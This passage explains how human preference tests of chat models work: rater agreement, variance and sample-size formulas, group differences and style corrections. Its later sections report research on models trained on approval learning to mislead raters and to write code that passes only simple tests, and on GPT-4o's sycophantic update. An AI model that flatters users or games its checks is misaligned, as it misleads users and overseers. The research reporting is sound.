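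Whole-conversation ratings mix several causes, which is a good reason not to rely on them to find out what went wrong. It is a weaker reason to omit them altogether, because users experience the same mixture when they decide whether to keep using a model. A developer could reasonably compare models mostly on final responses and also have a smaller group of people complete whole tasks with each model.

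A test that judges both single turns and whole conversations should report the two results separately. When the BlenderBot researchers pooled verdicts on single turns with verdicts on whole conversations, at a ratio of one to five, the win rate against the model without dialogue training averaged 67 percent, compared with 90 percent for the turn-by-turn method alone.

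## How much a few raters can establish

"Few raters" can mean that each prompt gets only a few ratings or that only a few people do all the rating. Suppose a developer wants three ratings for each of 500 prompts, or 1,500 in total. Three people could each rate every prompt, or 300 people could rate five prompts each. A rater who loves bulleted lists would supply a third of the ratings in the first case but only one in 300 in the second.

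### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who had produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. A separate group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

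OpenAI hired both groups of raters through the same companies, but only the training group had to pass a screening test. The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a developer chose its raters carefully.

Some agreement is luck. Two people who flip coins to choose between two replies will agree half the time. A common correction for this is

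corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives 0 for raters who agree no more than chance would predict and 1 for raters who always agree. If chance agreement is 50 percent, OpenAI's figures become 0.45 and 0.55.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one model wins nearly every comparison. If two raters ignore the responses and each pick model A at random 90 percent of the time, they still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of prompts.

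For Llama 2-Chat, Meta reported a corrected measure called Gwet's AC2. It suits ordered scales like Meta's seven-point one because it can give partial credit when one rater calls a reply "better" and another calls it "slightly better". The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. Meta's scale and correction differ from OpenAI's, so the similarity between these values and OpenAI's corrected figures means little.

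Raters agreed least when the two models had similar win rates, as in the comparison with ChatGPT, and most when one model was clearly better. Competent raters can be expected to split when two replies are about equally good. A developer that discarded every comparison with low agreement would therefore lose the comparisons between closely matched models, which are often the ones it most needs to settle.

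### Why the number of people matters

To judge how far to trust a win rate, a developer needs its variance rather than agreement figures. The variance depends on the number of prompts, raters and ratings per prompt.

Count a win for model A as 1 and a loss as 0, and leave out ties. Each verdict then has four parts:

verdict = average + prompt effect + rater effect + residual

The average is A's win rate over all the prompts and raters the developer might have used. The prompt effect is how much this prompt favors A, and the rater effect is how much this rater leans toward A across all prompts. The residual is everything else, such as the rater's interest in the topic or a moment of inattention.

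Suppose there are N prompts with K ratings each, and R raters share the work equally. When the developer averages the verdicts, it averages N prompt effects, R rater effects and N × K residuals. The variance of an average of independent values is the variance of one value divided by how many there are, and the variances of independent parts add up. So

variance of the win rate = prompt variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × K)

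The square root of this is the standard error.

To see what the formula implies, take a prompt variance of 0.095, a rater variance of 0.005 and a residual variance of 0.15. These numbers are only illustrative, but they add up to 0.25, which is the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to go either way. A rater variance of 0.005 means that individual raters' win rates for A typically differ from the average by about 7 points (√0.005 = 0.071). If raters on average prefer A half the time, one of them might prefer it 57 percent of the time and another 43 percent. The standard errors are then, in percentage points:

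| Raters | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 1.7 |

With three raters, tripling the number of verdicts barely reduces the standard error, because the raters' personal tastes alone contribute 4.1 points (√(0.005 / 3)) however many prompts they judge. Spreading the original 500 verdicts over 40 people nearly halves the standard error, although the developer has to recruit and train more people.

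The usual 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error, or roughly 9 percentage points either way with three raters and 5 with forty. Three raters are enough to establish a very large difference, such as InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate against GPT-3. They couldn't establish which model people prefer from a result like Llama 2-Chat's 52.6 percent against ChatGPT.

Research on safety labels suggests that rater effects are large enough to matter. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated tests by resampling labels that people had given to real texts. Each test compared a simulated model that reproduced people's labels with one that also changed some of them at random, so a good test should favor the first model.

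One of their datasets consists of social media comments that people had labeled for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored who had given each label, 500 labels were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When they kept each batch's raters together, as in the original data, they needed 2,500. They tried only a handful of label counts, so the real increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. The size of the effect may not carry over to preferences between replies, but a calculation that assumes every verdict comes from a different person will understate the uncertainty in both cases.

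### How many verdicts a close comparison needs

Lee gives a simple formula for the number of decisive verdicts, n, that a test needs:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent, written as a fraction. This gives the test a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 60–40 split needs about 263 verdicts and a 55–45 split about 1,050. Halving the margin quadruples the work.

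The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, and even a very small correlation can make a close split undetectable. Lee calculates that if all the verdicts were correlated with one another at 0.0001, detecting a 55–45 split would take 1,174 of them, and that at 0.001 no number of verdicts would be enough.

One person's verdicts are correlated in this way because her taste affects all of them. In the illustration above, the correlation between her verdicts on two different prompts is 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02, twenty times the level at which a lone rater can no longer settle a 55–45 contest. Adding raters solves the problem. With the same variances, a developer would need more than 20 raters to detect a 55–45 split, even with unlimited prompts. With 40 raters, it would need about 2,200 prompts, each rated once.

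Lee found almost no correlation in Chatbot Arena's votes, but the check only compared votes on the same prompt, and few prompts had more than one vote, so it could hardly have found any. It also didn't cover the case that matters here, where one person casts many votes.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive verdicts to estimate how many the full test will need. In one example, model A wins 56 percent of 50 verdicts, which implies a full test of about 731. But a pilot that small has a standard error of 7 points. The true win rate could easily be 51 percent, which would require about 26,000 verdicts, or 63 percent, which would require about 160. It seems safer for a developer to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would change its plans and calculate the number of verdicts from that.

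A pilot is more useful for estimating how much raters differ, provided the developer records which rater gave each verdict (an anonymous number is enough). Suppose ten raters judge the same 50 prompts. If they all had the same overall leaning, the residuals alone would give their win rates a standard deviation of about 5.5 points (√(0.15 / 50)). With a rater variance of 0.005, it would be about 8.9 points. These two cases are hard to tell apart with ten raters and practically impossible with three, so a very small team can't measure the variation between raters, which is the main weakness of its result.

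### When a developer can ignore the rater term

The rater term drops out of the standard error when a claim concerns only the people who did the rating. If a publisher wants a writing assistant for its three editors and all three test it, their tastes aren't a sample from a larger group. With 500 prompts and one rating each, the standard error then falls from 4.6 to 2.2 points.

A win rate of 56 percent is then good evidence that these three people prefer model A on prompts of this kind. With the rater term included, the same result is less than one and a half standard errors from 50 percent, so it is poor evidence that users in general will prefer model A. The statement "our raters preferred the new model" is about the raters, but most readers will take it as a claim about users, and the developer usually means it that way.

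### What a majority vote adds

Many developers collect three ratings per prompt and take the majority verdict. Suppose that each of three raters is right 70 percent of the time, where "right" means giving the verdict that most of the relevant people would give, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4 percent

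So two extra ratings turn 70 percent into 78.4 percent.

Under the same assumptions, one can calculate how often each rater is right from how often raters agree. Two raters who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raters who are right 70 percent of the time would agree only 58 percent of the time. The 72.6 percent agreement among OpenAI's training raters would mean that each was right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of three about 93 percent.

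Those last figures are probably too optimistic, because raters can make the same mistakes. Suppose most raters are drawn to confident answers. On four fifths of the prompts this does no harm, and each rater is right 80 percent of the time. On the other fifth the worse reply sounds more confident, and each rater is right only 30 percent of the time. The average is still 70 percent, but a majority of three is now right 76 percent of the time, instead of the 78.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. The gap widens as the panel grows. With a thousand raters, the majority would almost always be right if errors were independent, but would be right on only about 80 percent of prompts with this bias.

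Majority voting also changes what the win rate measures. If 60 percent of people prefer model A's reply on every prompt, A wins 60 percent of individual verdicts. With the same preferences, A wins 64.8 percent of prompts by a majority of three raters, and nearly all of them with a very large panel. The individual figure estimates how often a random person prefers A on a random prompt, while the majority figure estimates how often A is the more popular choice. Both are legitimate, but readers can't compare one developer's majority win rate with another's average of individual verdicts.

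For most comparisons, averaging the individual verdicts is better than taking a majority vote, because the average reflects how divided the raters were. Majority votes are more useful for deciding about single prompts, for example when an engineer wants a list of the requests that a new model handles worse than the old one.

### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

In the table above, 40 raters giving 1,500 verdicts produce a standard error of 2.0 points on 500 prompts and 1.7 points on 1,500 prompts. The error is smaller with more prompts because a second rating of an old prompt reduces only the residual term, while a rating of a new prompt also reduces the prompt term. If new prompts are free, rating each prompt once always gives the most precise average win rate for a fixed number of verdicts.

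Prompts are not always free. Somebody may have to write them, clean private details out of them or hold a whole conversation to produce them. The number of ratings per prompt that gives the smallest standard error for the money is then

K = √((residual variance / prompt variance) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a rating))

With the illustrative variances, K is 1.3 if a prompt costs as much as a rating and 2.5 if it costs four times as much. Meta had annotators produce thousands of multi-turn conversations for Llama 2-Chat, so collecting three ratings per prompt may have been sensible because the prompts were expensive. A company with a large log of usable messages has less reason to collect that many.

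Recent research on this trade-off appears to give the opposite advice. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fixed the total number of labels and simulated tests in which two models tried to match human labels. They conclude that collecting more labels per item is often better than collecting more items. They also note that the habit of collecting three to five labels per item comes from research on making training data, not on testing models.

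Their detailed results depend on what the test measures, however. Some of their measures compare the full spread of people's answers with the spread of a model's answers, and these often needed more than ten labels per item. Accuracy, which checks only whether the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer, usually did best with one label per item or very few. In one simulation with 2,500 toxicity labels, the better model had the higher accuracy 86 percent of the time when each of 2,500 items had one label. With five labels for each of 500 items, this fell to 70 percent, and with 100 labels for each of 25 items, to 41 percent. (It can fall below half presumably because two models often tie on so few items.)

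*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulated data. Using more items with fewer ratings each worked better for counting the items on which one model came closer to human ratings than the other, while more ratings per item worked better for measuring the average distance from human ratings.

A preference win rate is an average over prompts and doesn't require detailed knowledge of opinion on any one of them, so it should behave more like accuracy, which agrees with the formula. The formula is the stronger argument because none of these simulations used preferences between chat replies.

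Extra ratings of the same prompt are worth paying for when the developer wants to know how opinion divides. If 60 percent of readers love a joke and 40 percent find it offensive, neither a single rating per prompt nor the average over 500 prompts will show the split. A reasonable design gives most prompts one rating and a random tenth of them several, which is enough to measure agreement at little extra cost.

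Asking each rater to rank many replies at once yields more comparisons, but they aren't independent. To collect training data, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one rater on one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found such comparisons so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as separate examples. In a test, a developer that counted the 36 comparisons as independent verdicts would greatly understate its standard error.

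Choosing prompts on which verdicts vary less can also reduce the number of prompts needed. Lee compared votes on the same pairs of models in Chatbot Arena and on MT-Bench's fixed questions, and estimated that verdicts varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena. The true difference may be smaller. Most Arena prompts had a single vote, so Lee's method couldn't separate a prompt that favors one model from a voter with an unusual opinion, and it attributed all of the variation to the prompts. A developer that replaced real messages with fixed questions would also be measuring something less relevant, though more precisely.

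Some researchers try to get more from a budget by choosing which comparisons people should judge. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* proposes a way to choose them that makes the margins of error as narrow as possible for a given cost. The method can also combine scarce human verdicts with plentiful ones from a model judge. Lee proves that if one model's advantage is spread thinly over many kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the verdicts among them does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to its share of the test. Concentrating verdicts on a few kinds helps only if the advantage is concentrated in those kinds.

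### The case for a small trained team

One advantage of a small team is consistency, although the arithmetic favors using many people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after testing how well they spotted potentially harmful replies and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. It trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, although helpfulness had taken priority when it collected the training data. A constantly changing crowd would struggle to apply a rule like that consistently.

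Expertise is another reason. Most people can't tell which of two replies about contract law is correct, and hiring more of them doesn't help if they all miss the same error. A team that includes a lawyer, a doctor and a few programmers can send each prompt to someone who understands it. But with only one lawyer, that person's taste determines the whole result for legal prompts. If the developer publishes a separate win rate for law, R in the formula is 1 for that rate, however many people worked on the rest of the test. Hiring two or three lawyers and dividing the legal prompts among them would be better, even if each prompt still gets only one rating.

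A small team also makes it easier to keep the prompts confidential, which is especially important when they are real users' messages. Each additional rater is another person who reads private conversations and could leak the test set. A developer can have five employees work on a secure computer, but it has much less control over 300 people working from home.

Training makes raters more alike, which reduces the rater variance and lowers the standard error, but it doesn't bring their shared standard any closer to what users want. If raters follow instructions to reward caution, and users find the cautious replies tiresome, a well-trained team will produce a precise but wrong estimate of users' preferences. The standard error won't reflect this mistake because it is calculated as if the raters were a random sample of the people whose opinion matters.

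Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on particular raters. The second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training group did. The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of the groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of contractors in the four training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of contractors in the remaining group with 69.6 percent accuracy.

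This is good evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. It is much weaker evidence about the general public, because all the raters came through the same hiring companies. The researchers say their method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

### How much preferences differ between groups

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, has run one of the largest tests of whether different groups prefer different models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports the results of this project, called HUMAINE, for 28 models and 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Prolific recruited people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in each country, and collected at least 1,848 comparisons from every group.

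Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them in both countries. Older participants also called ties more often, 12.5 percent of the time compared with 9.7 percent among the youngest.

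Rankings can exaggerate disagreement between groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close for the researchers to separate, and a tiny change in preference can move such a model several places, so an average shift of 2.8 places may reflect fairly small differences in win rates. This affects all three kinds of group, so it doesn't explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier summary based on 27 models, said that differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

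Participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked more about music and older people more about health, a model that is good on health would rise with age even if everyone had the same taste in replies. For predicting which model each group will prefer in daily use, this hardly matters. It does matter for a developer with a fixed set of prompts, since hiring older raters to judge younger people's messages might not reproduce the age difference. (Prolific also sells access to the kind of varied panel that its study recommends.)

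*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of countries. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and most of them chatted with some of 21 models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States.

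PRISM asked participants to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects, so it probably shows more disagreement than ordinary use would. The topic also changed how the models ranked. Zephyr, for example, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything. Topics don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants wrote nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists, and they still differed in which replies they liked.

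PRISM also tests small panels directly. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a representative national sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and checked how much the whole sample liked that model. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the whole sample liked less. Even panels of 100 gave noisy results, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models.

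The makeup of the panel mattered as well as its size. In the American sample, the models chosen by panels of 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white participants did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for everyone who wasn't white. A model that suits the population well on average can therefore suit a minority poorly. No model came close to pleasing everyone. Participants rated even the most popular model's reply highest at most 45 percent of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

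A developer that knows who its users are can correct for some of this by weighting groups of raters, just as it can weight kinds of prompts. Prolific did so with census figures. Suppose model A wins 56 percent of comparisons among raters under 35 and 46 percent among older ones. If four fifths of the panel is under 35, the model's overall win rate is 54 percent. If only half the users are that young, weighting lowers the figure to 51 percent. But weighting can't help if a group has no raters, and if a group has only one or two, the result depends heavily on them. A team of three could include one older person, but the developer couldn't tell her age group's taste from her own.

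## Why a preferred answer may not be a better one

A large and representative panel can establish which replies people prefer, but those replies may still be worse than the ones they reject. A rater's verdict can be taken to show which reply the rater liked, which the user would have liked, which is correct, or which serves the user later.

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks two chat models whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Model A confidently says yes, with headings, a bulleted list of doses and a tip about taking the tablets with food. Model B tells her in two plain sentences not to take it, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and to ask a pharmacist about acetaminophen instead.

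A rater with no medical training may well choose A because it looks more thorough, and a preference test would record only that choice. The woman would have chosen B because she is standing in a shop and wants a quick answer, although she knows no better than the rater which reply is right. B is correct, but warfarin can also cause bleeding inside a joint. If her knee is swollen, the most useful reply would include a question about the swelling and advice to see a doctor promptly, and neither A nor B includes these.

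### When the rater is not the user

Ouyang and colleagues asked OpenAI's contractors to infer each user's intention as well as they could, but warned that contractors might misread that intention because they hadn't written the prompt and had only its text.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of the section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, gives some idea of how much this matters. Three experts judged 100 comparisons on which the original users had already voted. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few comparisons, chance could shift that figure by at least 9 points either way, so the true rate may be no lower than the roughly 73 percent at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other. Misreading users' intentions may therefore add little disagreement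 beyond ordinary differences in taste, although the two projects used very different prompts.

A developer can avoid the problem by asking the users themselves. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that works this way. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's own app, which occasionally offers a comparison that they can skip before seeing any replies. If they accept, the app shows one reply from the model they have been using and one from a rival, with the models' names hidden. They choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the reply they preferred.

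The rival model has to continue a conversation that it mostly didn't write, so Scale AI's ranking formula includes a term for any advantage or disadvantage this creates. Preferences also differ between age groups, and the users are fairly unusual. Their median age is 31, and almost 89 percent have been to college.

### Length, formatting and waiting time

Showdown's users strongly favored longer replies to their own messages. A reply that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time and lost 20 percent. The remaining 13 percent or so were presumably ties, and without them the longer reply won about 77 percent of the time. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, and most pairs of replies probably differ by much less.

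Users also preferred replies with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text rather than Markdown, the notation that chat apps turn into headings, bold text and lists. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but the slower models may simply have given better answers.

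This makes Showdown's results on extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, hard to interpret. Scale AI tested three Claude models with and without it. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on the easier ones, which were far more common. In the published scores, the versions without extended thinking lead by 26 to 42 points, equivalent to winning about 54 to 56 percent of the time. But those scores include a loading-time adjustment that penalizes slow models. Before any adjustment, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place and the two versions of Opus 4 shared sixth.

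So the apparent harm from thinking comes at least partly from the adjustment. Thinking also showed no clear benefit, and Scale AI concludes that extra computation does little for everyday conversation. But users may also not notice when it helps, for example by preventing an error they wouldn't have spotted.

People also seem to respond to length when they judge answers to research questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates that a difference in length changed the win rate by 21.4 percentage points. Differences in content had no significant effect, though the paper's measure of them may have been too crude to capture what readers cared about.

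### The statistical correction for style

A developer can estimate how much style contributes to a model's wins and remove that part from its score. The usual method adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + c·d)

The strengths a and b work as before, and σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). In the new term, d is the difference between the two replies in some feature, such as length, and c is how much that feature affects verdicts. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit all the verdicts. To correct for several features, the developer gives each its own c and d.

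Suppose a − b is 0.1 and c is 0.1 for every 100 extra tokens. When the replies are equally long, A wins σ(0.1) = 52.5 percent of the time. When A's reply is 300 tokens longer, it wins σ(0.1 + 0.1 × 3) = σ(0.4) = 59.9 percent of the time. If A's replies were usually about 300 tokens longer, an uncorrected ranking would show A well ahead, mostly because of length.

The result is sensitive to c. If A wins 59.9 percent of comparisons with replies 300 tokens longer, but c is 0.15 instead of 0.1, then a − b is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, and A would win only 48.8 percent at equal length. To estimate c, the developer needs replies whose lengths vary. If A's reply were exactly 300 tokens longer on every prompt, verdicts on these two models alone couldn't show whether A won because of its length or its quality.

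Developers also have to choose how to measure length. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length between two replies by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens counts as slightly longer than one of 500 (20 / 1,020 = 0.02), while one of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20 (20 / 60 = 0.33). Scale's correction uses the plain difference in tokens, which is 20 in both cases, so it would treat them alike.

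In Arena's data, length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. After correction for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. On Showdown, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

One objection to correcting for length is that some replies are longer because they are better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an answer that includes its reasoning step by step. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies, reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in models' answers. In cases like these, c partly measures quality, and the correction takes away credit that the longer reply deserved. Arena acknowledges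 a similar problem with its later correction for sentiment, since cheerful answers may also be better.

A developer could separate the two effects by padding a random half of a set of replies, without adding information, and seeing how much the verdicts change. This would measure raters' taste for padding without penalizing useful detail. Li and colleagues say they hope to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

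Until then, it seems best to publish both scores. The uncorrected score better predicts which model people will choose. A large gap between the two is a reason to suspect that a developer has tuned its model to please voters, as Meta apparently did with the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick. Neither score is a good measure of accuracy, because the correction doesn't penalize a short, plain answer that is wrong.

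### Factual errors that raters miss

Raters penalize a refusal more than a false statement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, while another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

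In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, then checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for the assertive answers.

Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on human preferences or a stand-in for them, then asked people whether individual answers were correct. The share of answers people accepted as correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models were barely more accurate. In one test, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

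These raters earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to try. But they had only three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, too little time to read the whole passage. For programs they had ten minutes and could run the code, yet the share of faulty programs they accepted still rose by 18 percentage points after the training. In a pilot, raters had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

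Medical advice is a particularly worrying case because most readers can't check it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed laypeople answers from GPT-3 and from doctors on a health website. Participants judged 87 percent of the less accurate GPT-3 answers and 81 percent of the doctors' answers to be valid, not a significant difference. The two kinds were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the result, but participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand. The "less accurate" group included answers that physicians had mostly marked as "maybe" accurate, so not all were clearly wrong.

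A more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), is somewhat more encouraging. In it, 115 people judged 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot, and they trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Still, 11 percent believed the inaccurate advice on heartburn, and 36 percent believed the inaccurate advice on a headache with disturbed vision.

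This survey barely tested the effect of tone, because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice. Its finding that a confident tone made little difference is therefore weak evidence against the experiment with assertive answers. Denecke and Gabarron also judged which advice was accurate without asking a clinician.

Citations can make a reply seem reliable even when they don't support its claims. Miroyan and colleagues used a model to check whether the pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims. Users favored replies with irrelevant citations almost as much as replies with supporting ones (the effects were 0.273 and 0.285 on the same scale). By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that people penalized replies whose citations didn't match the reference list. This may be because readers can see a mismatched reference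 in the reply but have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

Preferences contain some information about accuracy. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared answers while able to see the relevant background material. They preferred one answer in 57 cases and called the answers equally good in another 39. Their preference matched a model judge's correctness score in 41 of the 57 cases, or 72 percent, though the sample is small and the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way.

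### Liked now, regretted later

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users. It flattered them and, more harmfully, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

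The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests with fixed datasets, including most of those that measured behavior. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model.

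The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed the launch. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose the latter, which it later called "the wrong call".

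OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward signals. It believes the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to seek good ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

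The account contains no figures, and OpenAI didn't measure whether the update left users worse off. Still, it is good evidence that asking users about their own conversations doesn't reliably show what is good for them, even though it avoids misreading their intentions. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over bad behavior even when A/B results looked good.

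Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern with Anthropic's Claude. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate collection of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

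Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These weren't necessarily the people who had given a thumbs-up, so the study doesn't show that approval turned into regret. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a model.

Paid raters are in an even worse position to judge later effects. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors had to say whether a reply was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. Instead, they asked about things raters could see, such as violent content. To learn about later effects, a developer could ask users after a week or a month whether they followed the advice and how it turned out, though many wouldn't answer.

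### Guidelines, experts and fact-checking

Written guidelines can tell raters what to value. OpenAI's, for example, put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Guidelines work best for faults that raters can recognize. Raters can try to ignore formatting when told to, but telling them to value accuracy won't help them spot the error in an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin if they don't know the combination is dangerous.

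*Style Over Substance* reports that asking for separate marks on accuracy and other qualities significantly improved the verdicts of model judges, especially on accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers. A result from Hosking and colleagues suggests why. When they showed crowdworkers some answers alongside the wrong question, the crowdworkers rightly called the answers irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the facts hadn't changed. A bad general impression seems to affect marks that are supposed to be separate. The researchers think precise instructions, several examples and trained raters would partly fix this.

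Expert raters can recognize errors that most people would miss. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected 70 medication questions sent to a German hospital's drug information service. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, compared the service's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, without knowing which was which. All three preferred the service's answers overall and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Even a doctor can overlook an error outside her own specialty, so a developer that tests medication advice would be wise to include specialists, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

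Experts can also have prejudices about models. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source of each answer rated GPT-3 below the doctors on accuracy, while physicians who didn't know rated them about the same. Each group had different physicians, which may explain some of the gap, but hiding the source is an easy precaution.

How much length sways a vote may depend as much on the kind of question as on who is judging. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, the length effect was 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. *SciArena* treats this as evidence of more reliable votes. But Miroyan and colleagues found an effect of only 0.156 among ordinary users who were looking up facts, less than half the figure for all their prompts (0.334), so the lower figure in *SciArena* doesn't necessarily mean that experts care less about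 length.

The most direct way to keep raters from missing errors is to check the facts before they judge. A note saying that warfarin and ibuprofen together can cause serious bleeding would probably make most raters choose model B. But careful checking is slow. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer to each reading question in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The checker also has to decide which errors matter, because raters told of a wrong date may penalize it as heavily as a wrong dose.

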